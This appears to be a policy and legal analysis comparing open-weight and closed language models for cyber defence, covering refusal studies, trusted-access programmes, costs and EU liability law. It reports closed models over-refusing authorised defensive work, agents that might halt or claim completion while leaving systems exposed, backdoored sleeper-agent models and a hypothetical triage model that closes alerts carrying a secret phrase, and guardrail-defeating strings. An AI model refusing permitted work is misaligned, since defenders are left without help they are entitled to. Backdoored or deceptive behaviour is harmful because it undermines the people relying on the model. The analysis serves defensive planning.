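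GLM 5.2 also left some uncertainty. A commentary published by SANS, a security training organisation, says that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because the agents left test code that looked just like real malware. Its author helped write an incident post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". This statement is more notable because the company hosts open models and so has an interest in them. OpenAI's report states that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe, which is a point in favour of guardrails.

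### How often closed models refuse defenders

The best evidence on real defensive requests comes from an American student competition in which teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 of the students' prompts and the answers of three models. Since every prompt came from an authorised defender, every refusal was a mistake. The two closed models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, refused 19.5% and 10.2% of the prompts, while the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B refused 6.6%.

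The rate depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weaknesses before an attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Words such as "exploit" or "payload" nearly tripled the refusal rate, from 11.2% to 30.5%. Students who said they were authorised got more refusals (21.8%) than those who didn't (11.6%). They may have mentioned their authority mainly when asking for something sensitive, but that explains only part of the gap, because the rate fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed the claims of authorisation from refused prompts and retried the same tasks. Attackers often pretend to be authorised, so the models may have learned to treat the claim as suspicious.

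The figures probably overstate outright refusals because they include vague answers, and the models tested date from 2024. Although the refusal rate for log analysis was 0%, Hugging Face still met refusals when it tried to analyse logs two years later, probably because the logs were full of the attackers' code. The name of a task therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a model will help with it.

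Newer models may be stricter in some areas. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026) tested seven closed models and three open-weight ones on 430 known software flaws. Each model received three separate requests for each flaw: find and explain it, write a proof of concept (a small demonstration that the flaw is real), and write an exploit that uses it to break in. Security experts rated how much each proof of concept would help an attacker. The researchers counted all the explanations and the 157 less dangerous proofs of concept as safe, making 587 safe requests, and the other 703 as risky.

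Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28–62% of the safe ones. Much of this over-refusal came from declining to write any proof of concept. Companies also need help finding and explaining flaws so they can fix their own software. GPT-6 Astra declined only 5 of the 430 requests of this kind, while Claude Opus 5.5 declined about half. The open-weight models refused almost nothing, safe or risky. One refused ten of its 1,290 requests, another refused five and GLM 5.3 refused none.

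Explaining a good purpose didn't reliably help. In a smaller test, the researchers added a sentence to each request, such as one saying that the user was on a security team. Opus 5.5 then accepted fewer safe requests (37.0–50.7%, down from 53.4%), and GPT-5.6 Terra became more willing to help with risky ones. The other three models hardly changed.

Developers have good reasons for caution. When the researchers gave one of the open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a proof of concept from the most dangerous category, it produced a working exploit for 26 of 27 flaws, compared with 15 without one. It is also hard to separate safe proofs of concept from risky ones. Any two of the experts agreed on this only 82.4% of the time, so no guardrail could satisfy all of them.

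The tests covered known software flaws, not the logs of a live attack, so they don't measure how often a model would refuse work like Hugging Face's. But they suggest why a defender can't rely on rephrasing refused requests. An automated agent may not rephrase at all, and Campbell and colleagues warn that it could leave a system exposed while reporting that it had finished. Opus 4.8 processed an average of nearly 250,000 tokens (word fragments) before a refusal, so an agent could also stop partway through a job.

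### Trusted-access programmes

Developers mainly address this problem through trusted-access programmes, which give verified defenders a closed model with fewer cyber restrictions. CyberDualEval found that 99.5% of the tested closed models' refusals came from filters around the model or from the service switching to another model, rather than from the model declining in its own words. This helps explain why trusted access can work, since a developer can relax a filter for one customer without retraining the model.

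OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can request access for a whole team. In April, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer requests, for defenders who pass further checks. The same month, Anthropic launched its Cyber Verification Program for people who do work such as penetration testing. Developers can also limit a model to chosen organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

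One criticism of Hugging Face is that it could have applied to these programmes months before the attack, and approval might have spared it the refusals. This is partly fair, since a company that hosts much of the world's open AI software could expect to need help with malware one day, but the disclosure doesn't say whether it had applied.

But a company can't always rely on approval in an emergency. If it discovers the problem on a Saturday night, it may have to wait for someone to review its application. Approval for one kind of work may not cover another, and the developer can change its filters or suspend an account. The SANS commentary argues that the fallback should be a tested model, not an exception process.

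A sensible deployer could use both kinds of model, relying on the stronger closed model for most of the work and keeping the open-weight model ready in case the closed one refuses or its service fails. The deployer can check this arrangement with little effort. Every few months, it can give both models the records of an old incident, including the malware, and see whether each completes the analysis. The test should use the same accounts and software that staff would use in an emergency.

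### Practical differences

Deployers can run an open-weight model on their own machines or buy access over the internet from one of the many companies that host such models. Buying access is easier but gives up some of the advantages. In CyberDualEval, all ten refusals recorded for the open-weight MiMo V2.6 Pro came from the hosting company's filter.

| | Open-weight model on own machines | Open-weight model on another company's service | Closed model |
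|---|---|---|---|
| Who else receives the data? | Nobody | The host | The developer or its cloud partner |
| Who can block a request from outside? | Nobody, though the model may refuse | The host | The developer |
| Who decides when to change the version? | The deployer | Usually the host | The developer |
| Can the deployer examine the weights? | Yes | Yes, by downloading its own copy | No |
| Who keeps the service running? | The deployer | The host | The developer |

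**Capability.** The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, but the gap varies by task, and refusals can cancel it out. In CyberDualEval, the three open-weight models completed 62–68% of the safe tasks that the researchers could check automatically, more than any closed model, because a refusal counted as a failure. Opus 5.5, a closed model, succeeded on 78.1% of the tasks it accepted. Under a stricter definition of "safe" that excluded more proofs of concept, Opus 5.5 completed 66.2% of the tasks and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.1%. A deployer should therefore compare how much of its own work each model completes, not only how often each model succeeds on the tasks it accepts.

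**Cost and hardware.** The memory a model needs, in bytes, is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. A model with 700 billion parameters needs about 1,400 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Compressed to 4 bits each, it needs about 350 gigabytes, still far more than an office computer has. In comments on Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader worried that small defenders would need a huge server. Another replied that four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, could run GLM 5.2 well enough for this kind of investigation.

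Whether running an open-weight model on a rented server is cheaper than paying for a closed one depends mostly on how often the deployer uses it. Suppose a suitable server costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year, and a closed model costs $5 per million tokens. If triage takes 50,000 tokens per alert, the closed model costs 25 cents an alert, and the server becomes cheaper only above about 2,300 alerts a day. Canale's simulated company, with 4,640 false alarms a day, would save money by renting the server if it could handle that volume, but a clinic with 50 alerts a day would not. Renting the server for just a ten-day emergency would cost less than $6,000, so even a clinic could afford an open-weight model as a fallback, provided it had someone who could set it up. These prices are invented and leave out staff, who may cost more than the hardware.

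**Confidentiality.** Attack records often contain passwords, customer data and details of weaknesses that the defender hasn't fixed yet. Hugging Face kept all of this in-house by running GLM 5.2 on its own machines. It could not have reliably removed the passwords before sending the logs elsewhere, because its first search had found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. It also didn't yet know whose model had attacked it, and if it had used OpenAI's service, it would have sent the evidence to the company responsible for the attack.

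Closed-model developers can promise not to store a customer's data, but this conflicts with their need to watch for misuse. When OpenAI expanded its programme in April 2026, it warned that customers who wanted this kind of privacy might face limits on its most permissive models. A defender may therefore have to choose between fewer refusals and more privacy. Running an open model on the defender's own systems keeps the data in-house, but this is an advantage only if those systems are secure. A deployer that runs its model on a network the intruder controls could expose the whole investigation.

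A downloaded model stays the same until the deployer replaces it, so earlier test results still apply. A closed model can change between tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol apparently did in the Splunk game. Filters can also change from one version to the next. In CyberDualEval, GPT-5.6 Sol processed about 26,500 tokens on average before a refusal, while the newer GPT-6.1 Sol processed 262. After such a change, an agent that could once do some useful work before the filter stopped it may stop almost immediately.

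But a model that never changes doesn't get better at stopping new attacks. The developer of a closed model can fix a newly discovered weakness for every customer overnight. A deployer with its own copy has to hear about the weakness, find a corrected version, test it and install it, and many deployers are already slow with ordinary software updates.

A tester who has an open model's weights can run as many staged attacks as the hardware allows, without interference from another company's filters. A closed model may refuse part of a test, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in Wang and colleagues' study. Having the weights also allows the tester to measure activity inside the model and the deployer to train it further on the deployer's past alerts. Few deployers have staff who can do this well, and the weights still don't reveal what data the developer used in training. For most deployers, the easier testing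 is probably worth more than the chance to examine the model's internal activity.

Someone who trains or alters a model can hide behaviour in it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A triage model with a similar flaw might handle alerts correctly but close any that contained an attacker's secret phrase. Staged attacks would not reveal the flaw unless they included the phrase.

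Both open and closed models could contain flaws that make them send data out or dismiss alerts, and customers can't inspect closed ones. Open-weight models carry an extra risk because anyone can modify one and publish it under a similar name, so many altered copies circulate. A deployer can reduce this risk by downloading from the original developer, checking that the file matches the published one, and avoiding file formats that can run code when opened. It should also cut the model off from the internet. That would stop a flawed model from sending data out but not from dismissing an alert, so a person or a second model still needs to check a sample of the alerts it closes.

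If a defender uses an open model, an attacker can download the same model and practise on it in private. Suppose one in 200 innocent-sounding explanations causes the triage model to close an alert. With their own copy, attackers can test thousands, find one that works and use only that one. Without a copy, they might have to try about 200 against the real system, and each failure would give the defender another chance to notice them.

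Closed models only partly protect against attackers practising on the model a defender uses. Attackers can usually buy access to the same service, though the developer may notice what they are doing. Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that text strings designed to defeat open models' guardrails also worked on several closed models. Defenders using either kind of model can make practice less useful by keeping their choice of model and its instructions secret, and by using ordinary rules that no wording can override, such as never letting a model close an alert about an administrator's account.

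A closed model usually comes with a contract, a help desk and engineers who restore the service when it fails. With an open-weight model, the deployer depends on its own staff unless it pays a vendor for help. Hugging Face had specialists and hardware that a typical hospital or shop doesn't have, so its quick switch to GLM 5.2 during an attack is a poor guide to what other deployers could manage. A small deployer might do better to buy monitoring from a vendor and ask which models the vendor uses and what the vendor does when a model refuses a request.

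### Should powerful open-weight models be available at all?

The United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI when Udinmwen's article appeared in August 2026. Defenders have reasons both to support and to oppose a ban, because the models that help them investigate attacks can also help attackers.

CyberDualEval provides some of the strongest evidence for restrictions. The three open-weight models completed 59–64% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check, while five of the seven closed models refused them all. A developer can suspend an attacker's account or tighten a filter, but it can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. Anyone with the weights can also train away any remaining refusals.

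Keeping a new capability inside closed models for a while lets developers give it to defenders first. If open-weight models catch up six months later, a company that installs updates monthly has about six chances to fix the flaws that the closed model found. The delay does much less for a hospital whose scanners run software that nobody updates, or for a small company that can't get into early-access programmes.

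Opponents of a ban on open-weight models can point to the Hugging Face incident. The attacking agents ran on OpenAI's own models with some safeguards off, so a ban would not have prevented the attack, but it would have removed the tool that the defenders used when closed models refused. Hospitals and banks would obey a ban, while criminals could keep the copies they already have or download new ones from abroad.

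The two sides are partly arguing about different models. Banning open models already in wide use would take little away from attackers and would deprive defenders of a useful fallback. Delaying the release of a much stronger open model could help defenders, but only if they can get the same capability another way and use the delay to fix their systems. Closed models' refusals weaken the case for a delay. If developers want governments to rely on closed models for defence, they need to show that an ordinary security team can get approval before an attack and complete a real investigation without a refusal.

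## Do defenders who rely on open models owe different duties?

The standard of care is generally the same, but the deployer of an open-weight model has to do different things to meet it. Under the GDPR, DORA and American negligence law, the security required depends on the risk and the circumstances, and none of them sets a higher or lower standard for open-weight models. Courts have decided so few cases about defensive AI that this conclusion rests on the wording of general rules rather than on rulings about open models. Some EU laws treat open-source software differently, but mainly to protect people who give it away, not organisations that use it.

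A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines controls the version, the settings and the hardware, so it can't easily blame anyone else for them. A customer of a closed model leaves much of this to the developer, but it still chose the service and has to cope when the service fails. A court would therefore examine different decisions in each case. A deployer that rents access to an open-weight model from a hosting company is mostly in the same position as a closed-model customer.

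### The duties compared

| Duty | Open-weight model on own machines | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the source | Confirm that the file is the original developer's | Find out which model the service uses and who receives the data |
| Testing before use | Test the installed version, after any compression or further training | Test through the account that staff will use, and count refusals |
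| Updates | Find, test and install fixes | Test again when the developer changes the model |
| Drift | Repeat the tests regularly | Repeat the tests regularly |
| Fallback | Keep spare hardware and someone who can restart the system | Keep a second model that doesn't depend on the same company |
| Incident data | Keep the model off the network under attack | Agree beforehand what staff may send, and on what terms |
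| Emergency access | Install the model and reserve the hardware | Get approval for security work |

A court could borrow a standard for checking a model's source from the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices. The Act suggests that companies that build other people's components into their products check whether a component gets regular security updates, look it up in public databases of known flaws, or run extra security tests. It doesn't require this of a hospital that only uses the software, but a hospital that skipped all of these checks would have trouble explaining why. The databases cover ordinary software better than model weights, so finding no known flaws is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. If a closed model's service will process personal data on the deployer's behalf, the GDPR requires the deployer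 to choose a supplier that offers sufficient guarantees.

Tests of either kind of model should count a refusal as a miss unless the alert then goes to a person. If a model refuses to examine a share *r* of the attacks and catches a share *c* of the rest, its real catch rate is:

(1 − *r*) × *c*

Suppose a closed model refuses to examine 10% of attacks and catches 95% of the rest. It catches 85.5% overall, fewer than an open-weight model that catches 90% and refuses none. If the refused alerts go straight to analysts who catch 90% of those attacks, the closed model and the analysts together catch 94.5%.

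An organisation that deploys an open-weight model has to find out about flaws itself, and sometimes no fix exists. Musser and colleagues expect some organisations to leave a flawed model running and limit the damage in other ways. They also warn that a repair may not work on copies that users have trained further, so a hospital that has customised its model can't assume the developer's fix will protect it. Reasonable care might then mean restricting the model, for example by no longer letting it close alerts that contain text an outsider could have written.

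Fixes for open-source software may also arrive late. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argue that AI can report flaws much faster than maintainers can check and repair them.

A customer using a closed model can catch large unannounced changes by running the same 50 old alerts through it every morning. At the 25 cents per alert in the earlier example, this would cost $12.50 a day. Deployers of open and closed models alike can't leave drift entirely to the developer, who doesn't know which attacks a hospital has missed or that its new scanners produce unusual traffic.

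A fallback matters for both open and closed models because either can stop working. A service that is available 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. If a second model is equally reliable and fails independently, both will be down at the same time for about 13 minutes a year. Two closed models hosted by the same cloud company may fail together, so they give much less protection.

Customers can also lose access to a closed model through no fault of their own. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable because Mythos could carry out attacks. DORA already requires financial firms to have exit plans for outside technology services that support critical functions. The rule applies to both closed models and rented open-weight models because the firm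 depends on a supplier in either case.

The deployer should also settle access and data questions before an emergency, because there won't be time to negotiate a contract during one. After an intrusion into its systems, Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model on their own machines "vetted and ready before an incident". Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told SC Media that he still used Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models' guardrails increasingly blocked legitimate analysis. That works only until Anthropic withdraws the old version, so a deployer that does the same needs a replacement ready.

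### Where EU law treats open source differently

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December.

The exemption does not protect a company that builds the free software into a commercial product. Suppose volunteers publish a malware detector, and a vendor includes it in a monitoring product for clinics. A defect in the detector lets through ransomware that disables a patient's monitor, injuring the patient. According to the introductory text of the European Union's directive, the patient could hold the vendor liable for the defect, but not the volunteers.

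Many open-weight models may not qualify for the exemption. Giving software away can still be a commercial activity, so a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service might be liable as a manufacturer. The exemption is also meant for software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, change and redistribute. Some developers release the weights but restrict their use or keep the training code private. No court has ruled on these points, because the directive does not apply yet.

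The Cyber Resilience Act makes similar distinctions. It gives lighter duties to open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that provide sustained support for free software intended for commercial use. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the non-binding guidance that the European Commission adopted on 27 July 2026.

| Who? | Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
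|---|---|
| A contributor who doesn't control releases | None |
| An individual who publishes software for free, without commercial activity | None |
| A steward | Keep a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some flaws and incidents |
| A vendor that builds free software into a product it sells | Full manufacturer's duties, including checks on the free component |
| A hospital that runs free software only for itself | None as a manufacturer |

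Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, while most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027. The Act normally requires an outside body to assess intrusion detection systems before they go on sale. The *FAQ item index*, a guide from the compliance company Sorena, notes that makers of open-source products of this kind may be able to do the assessment themselves if they publish the technical documentation.

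How a vendor delivers a model can matter more than whether the model is open. According to Orrick, the Act covers software that users install, but generally not software that they only reach over the internet. A vendor that installs an open-weight model on a hospital's server would therefore probably have duties that the operator of a remote service would not, unless that service is part of an installed product.

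The AI Act exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to its transparency rules, an exception that Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls "surprisingly limited". This exception changes little for defensive systems, because most of them are not high-risk anyway. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's open-source exceptions are for developers of open-source AI, so they don't excuse a hospital that uses such AI badly.

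A separate exception concerns general-purpose models, which include most language models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers of qualifying open models need not write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. These developers must still publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The exception does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

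This exemption can mean more work for a deployer. A company that builds on a closed model is entitled to documentation of the model's abilities and limits, but one that builds on an exempt open model may have to test for them itself. The open model's developer has to publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, but the European Commission's *Recital 104* notes that an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data.

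### When changing a model makes the deployer its maker

A deployer that changes a model can take on some of the developer's responsibilities. The trigger depends on the law:

| Law | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | An unforeseen change to the product's performance, purpose or type that adds or alters a hazard, followed by commercial use or supply | Liability without fault for injuries and other covered harm, but not for defects in unaffected parts |
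| Cyber Resilience Act | A substantial change, followed by commercial supply to others | Manufacturer's duties for the changed part, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall security |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Training that uses more than a third of the original model's computing power | A duty to document the change and the new training data |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | A substantial change to a high-risk system, or a new purpose that makes a system high-risk | The provider's duties |

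The AI Act's one-third threshold is far above the computing power a normal deployer would use. For a model of a given size, the computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the amount of text processed. If the developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a hospital would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. Training it on 100 million tokens of old alerts would take about one fifty-thousandth of that computing power.

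A small amount of training can still create a serious hazard. Suppose a hospital trains an open-weight model to disconnect suspicious machines by itself, a use the developer never planned for. The training would fall far below the AI Act's threshold, and the Cyber Resilience Act would not treat the hospital as a manufacturer if it used the system only internally. But the hospital might be liable as a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive if the system wrongly disconnected a patient's monitor. The directive can also cover an organisation that develops a product for its own use, so a hospital that built a new system around an unchanged model might be liable too.

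Whether the hospital is exempt depends on whether it uses the system in the course of a commercial activity. The directive's introductory text says products made for publicly funded services can still have a business character, so a public hospital could not assume it was exempt.

Amendments in July 2026 also changed when the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments clarify that a system that only assists users or improves performance isn't automatically a safety component if its failure would not endanger health or safety.

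### Stricter, lighter or equal duties?

With an open-weight model, nobody has to support the deployer, and attackers can practise on their own copy. These risks can be used to argue for stricter duties, but ordinary negligence law can already take them into account. If using an open-weight model raises a hospital's yearly chance of a €5 million breach from 2% to 3%, its expected loss rises by €50,000 a year. The cost-benefit test would then require any precaution that removed this extra risk for less than that. A separate, stricter rule would also apply to deployers that had already dealt with the problem, and could push them towards closed services that might refuse to help.

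The case for lighter duties rests on the public benefit of open models and the needs of small defenders. Pesoli and his co-authors argue that concerns about cost, access, auditability and independence make it unsafe for defenders to depend on a few leading developers. They recommend combining models with other security tools instead of treating open and closed models as rivals. But their argument is mainly a reason to keep open models available. Patients whose records leak did not choose the hospital's model, and the fact that it was free does not make them better able to bear the loss. A small clinic's limited staff can affect which precautions are reasonable, but that is true whichever model it uses.

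Careful deployers also miss attacks, so a missed attack doesn't prove a lack of care. The EU's Court of Justice has likewise rejected the idea that a breach alone proves inadequate security. Automatic compensation would insure victims without testing whether the deployer took care. It would be simpler, because victims would receive the same compensation without anyone having to argue about the model. It might also be good policy if deployers could insure against it, as British banks can spread the cost of scam refunds across their customers.

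A single standard of care, with different evidence for each kind of model, fits existing law best. It also leaves the deployer free to choose whichever model protects people better in tests.

### Two hospitals miss the same intrusion

Suppose two hospitals in the same EU country, Riverside and Hillcrest, suffer the same attack. At one o'clock on a Sunday morning, an intruder logs in with a stolen administrator's password and runs a script. Each hospital's security software sends an alert to a language model for triage. Riverside runs an open-weight model on its own server. The model classifies the script as routine maintenance and closes the alert. Hillcrest uses a closed model, which refuses to read the script because it contains attack code. The software marks the alert "not analysed" and leaves it in a queue. At five o'clock the intruder copies 40,000 patients' records from each hospital.

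If patients sue under the GDPR, both hospitals have to prove that their security was appropriate. Riverside would need to show where it got the model, which version it ran and how that version performed in tests. If the model had missed 6 of 300 staged attacks of different kinds, and similar products had done no better, choosing it would look reasonable.

Riverside would still have to explain why the model could close an alert about an administrator's account without a person checking it. If there were 15 such alerts a night, checking each for five minutes would have taken 75 minutes, which the hospital would struggle to call too burdensome. The patients might also complain that nobody reviewed a random 5% of the alerts the model closed, but the lack of that review probably didn't cause the harm, because it would have had only a one-in-20 chance of including this alert.

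Hillcrest can't argue that the attack was hard for its model to detect, because the model never examined the script. It would have to show that it had planned for refusals. Useful evidence would include tests with real attack code, an application for trusted access and a rule that sent refused alerts to a person or a second model. If the closed model refused 20 alerts a night, a person could check them all in 100 minutes. Hillcrest would also find it difficult to dispute causation, because an analyst who saw the alert at one o'clock would have had four hours to stop the theft.

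Hillcrest would be in a stronger position if it had set up a second model and tested it the previous month, only for an unexpected hardware fault to disable it that night. Riverside would be in a much weaker position if it had downloaded its model from an unknown account and never tested it. The comparison depends more on each hospital's preparation than on whether its model was open.

Having a supplier may not help Hillcrest recover much of a €2 million loss. If the contract caps liability at one year's fees of €40,000, Hillcrest can recover no more than that, and it might recover nothing if the contract allows the developer to refuse risky requests. Riverside, which deployed the open-weight model, has nobody to claim from unless it paid a vendor for support, but in this example the difference is worth at most €40,000.

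In the United States, the patients would have the burden of proof, and they might find carelessness easier to prove against Hillcrest. Its records would show that nobody had analysed the alert, whereas the patients suing Riverside would probably need an expert to explain why the model should not have closed the alert.
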